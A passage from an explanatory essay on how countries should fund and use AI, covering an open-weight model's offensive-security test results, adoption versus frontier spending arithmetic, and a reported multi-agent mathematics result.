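But an open model may be least adequate where a country needs it most. On the simulated network attack, the open-weight Kimi K3 succeeded in one attempt out of ten. In a separate test of 41 recent flaws in browser software, it never achieved the most serious kind of break-in, while the best closed models averaged about 20 such break-ins. A defender relying on Kimi K3 could miss weaknesses that an attacker with a closed model would find. Running it well also takes at least 64 advanced chips. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want governments to negotiate guaranteed access to frontier models and keep local copies of open ones in case the guarantees fail.

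### Extending the frontier or using what exists

The benefit a country gets from AI depends on what models can do and how much people use them. Suppose models can do 40% of a country's office work, but people use them for only a tenth of that, so AI does 4% of the work. A better model that could do 50% would raise this to 5%, while doubling the use of existing models would raise it to 8%. But if people already used models for nine-tenths of what they could do, the better model would add 9 percentage points, and full use of the old one would add only 4.

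For countries that still use little AI, this supports the Tony Blair Institute's view, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, that states will fall behind mainly by failing to use the AI available to them. The calculation leaves out the costs, and persuading hospitals or schools to change how they work can be slow and expensive.

A funder also has to consider how much others already spend. McGrew's rule that intelligence grows with the logarithm of compute implies that a given sum adds less where spending is already high. Adding $100 million to OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 would bring less than a thousandth of the gain from a tenfold increase. If a field with only $100 million followed the same rule, adding the same amount there would bring 30% of the gain from a tenfold increase. A tenfold increase at the frontier would then have to be worth about 350 times as much as one in the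 smaller field to justify funding the frontier instead.

It could be worth that much, because a better general model can help in thousands of fields. But private investors already pay for frontier models because they hope for large profits. They have less reason to pay for a speech model for a language with few speakers or a public test of hiring software, so a public funder can probably make more difference there.

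Some results seem to need the frontier. OpenAI reported a partial solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. According to Ravindran and colleagues, around 10,000 agents worked on it for 88 hours, while about 100 agents solved a related problem in 50 hours, using less than 1% of the agent time. They take this as evidence that splitting up a problem beats brute force, but the comparison is weak because the two problems may differ in difficulty. Ravindran and colleagues also make an observation that is more useful to researchers without many chips. Formally checking the main proof took only 17 hours, and once someone has published a proof in a form that a computer can check, other mathematicians can build on it without repeating the search.
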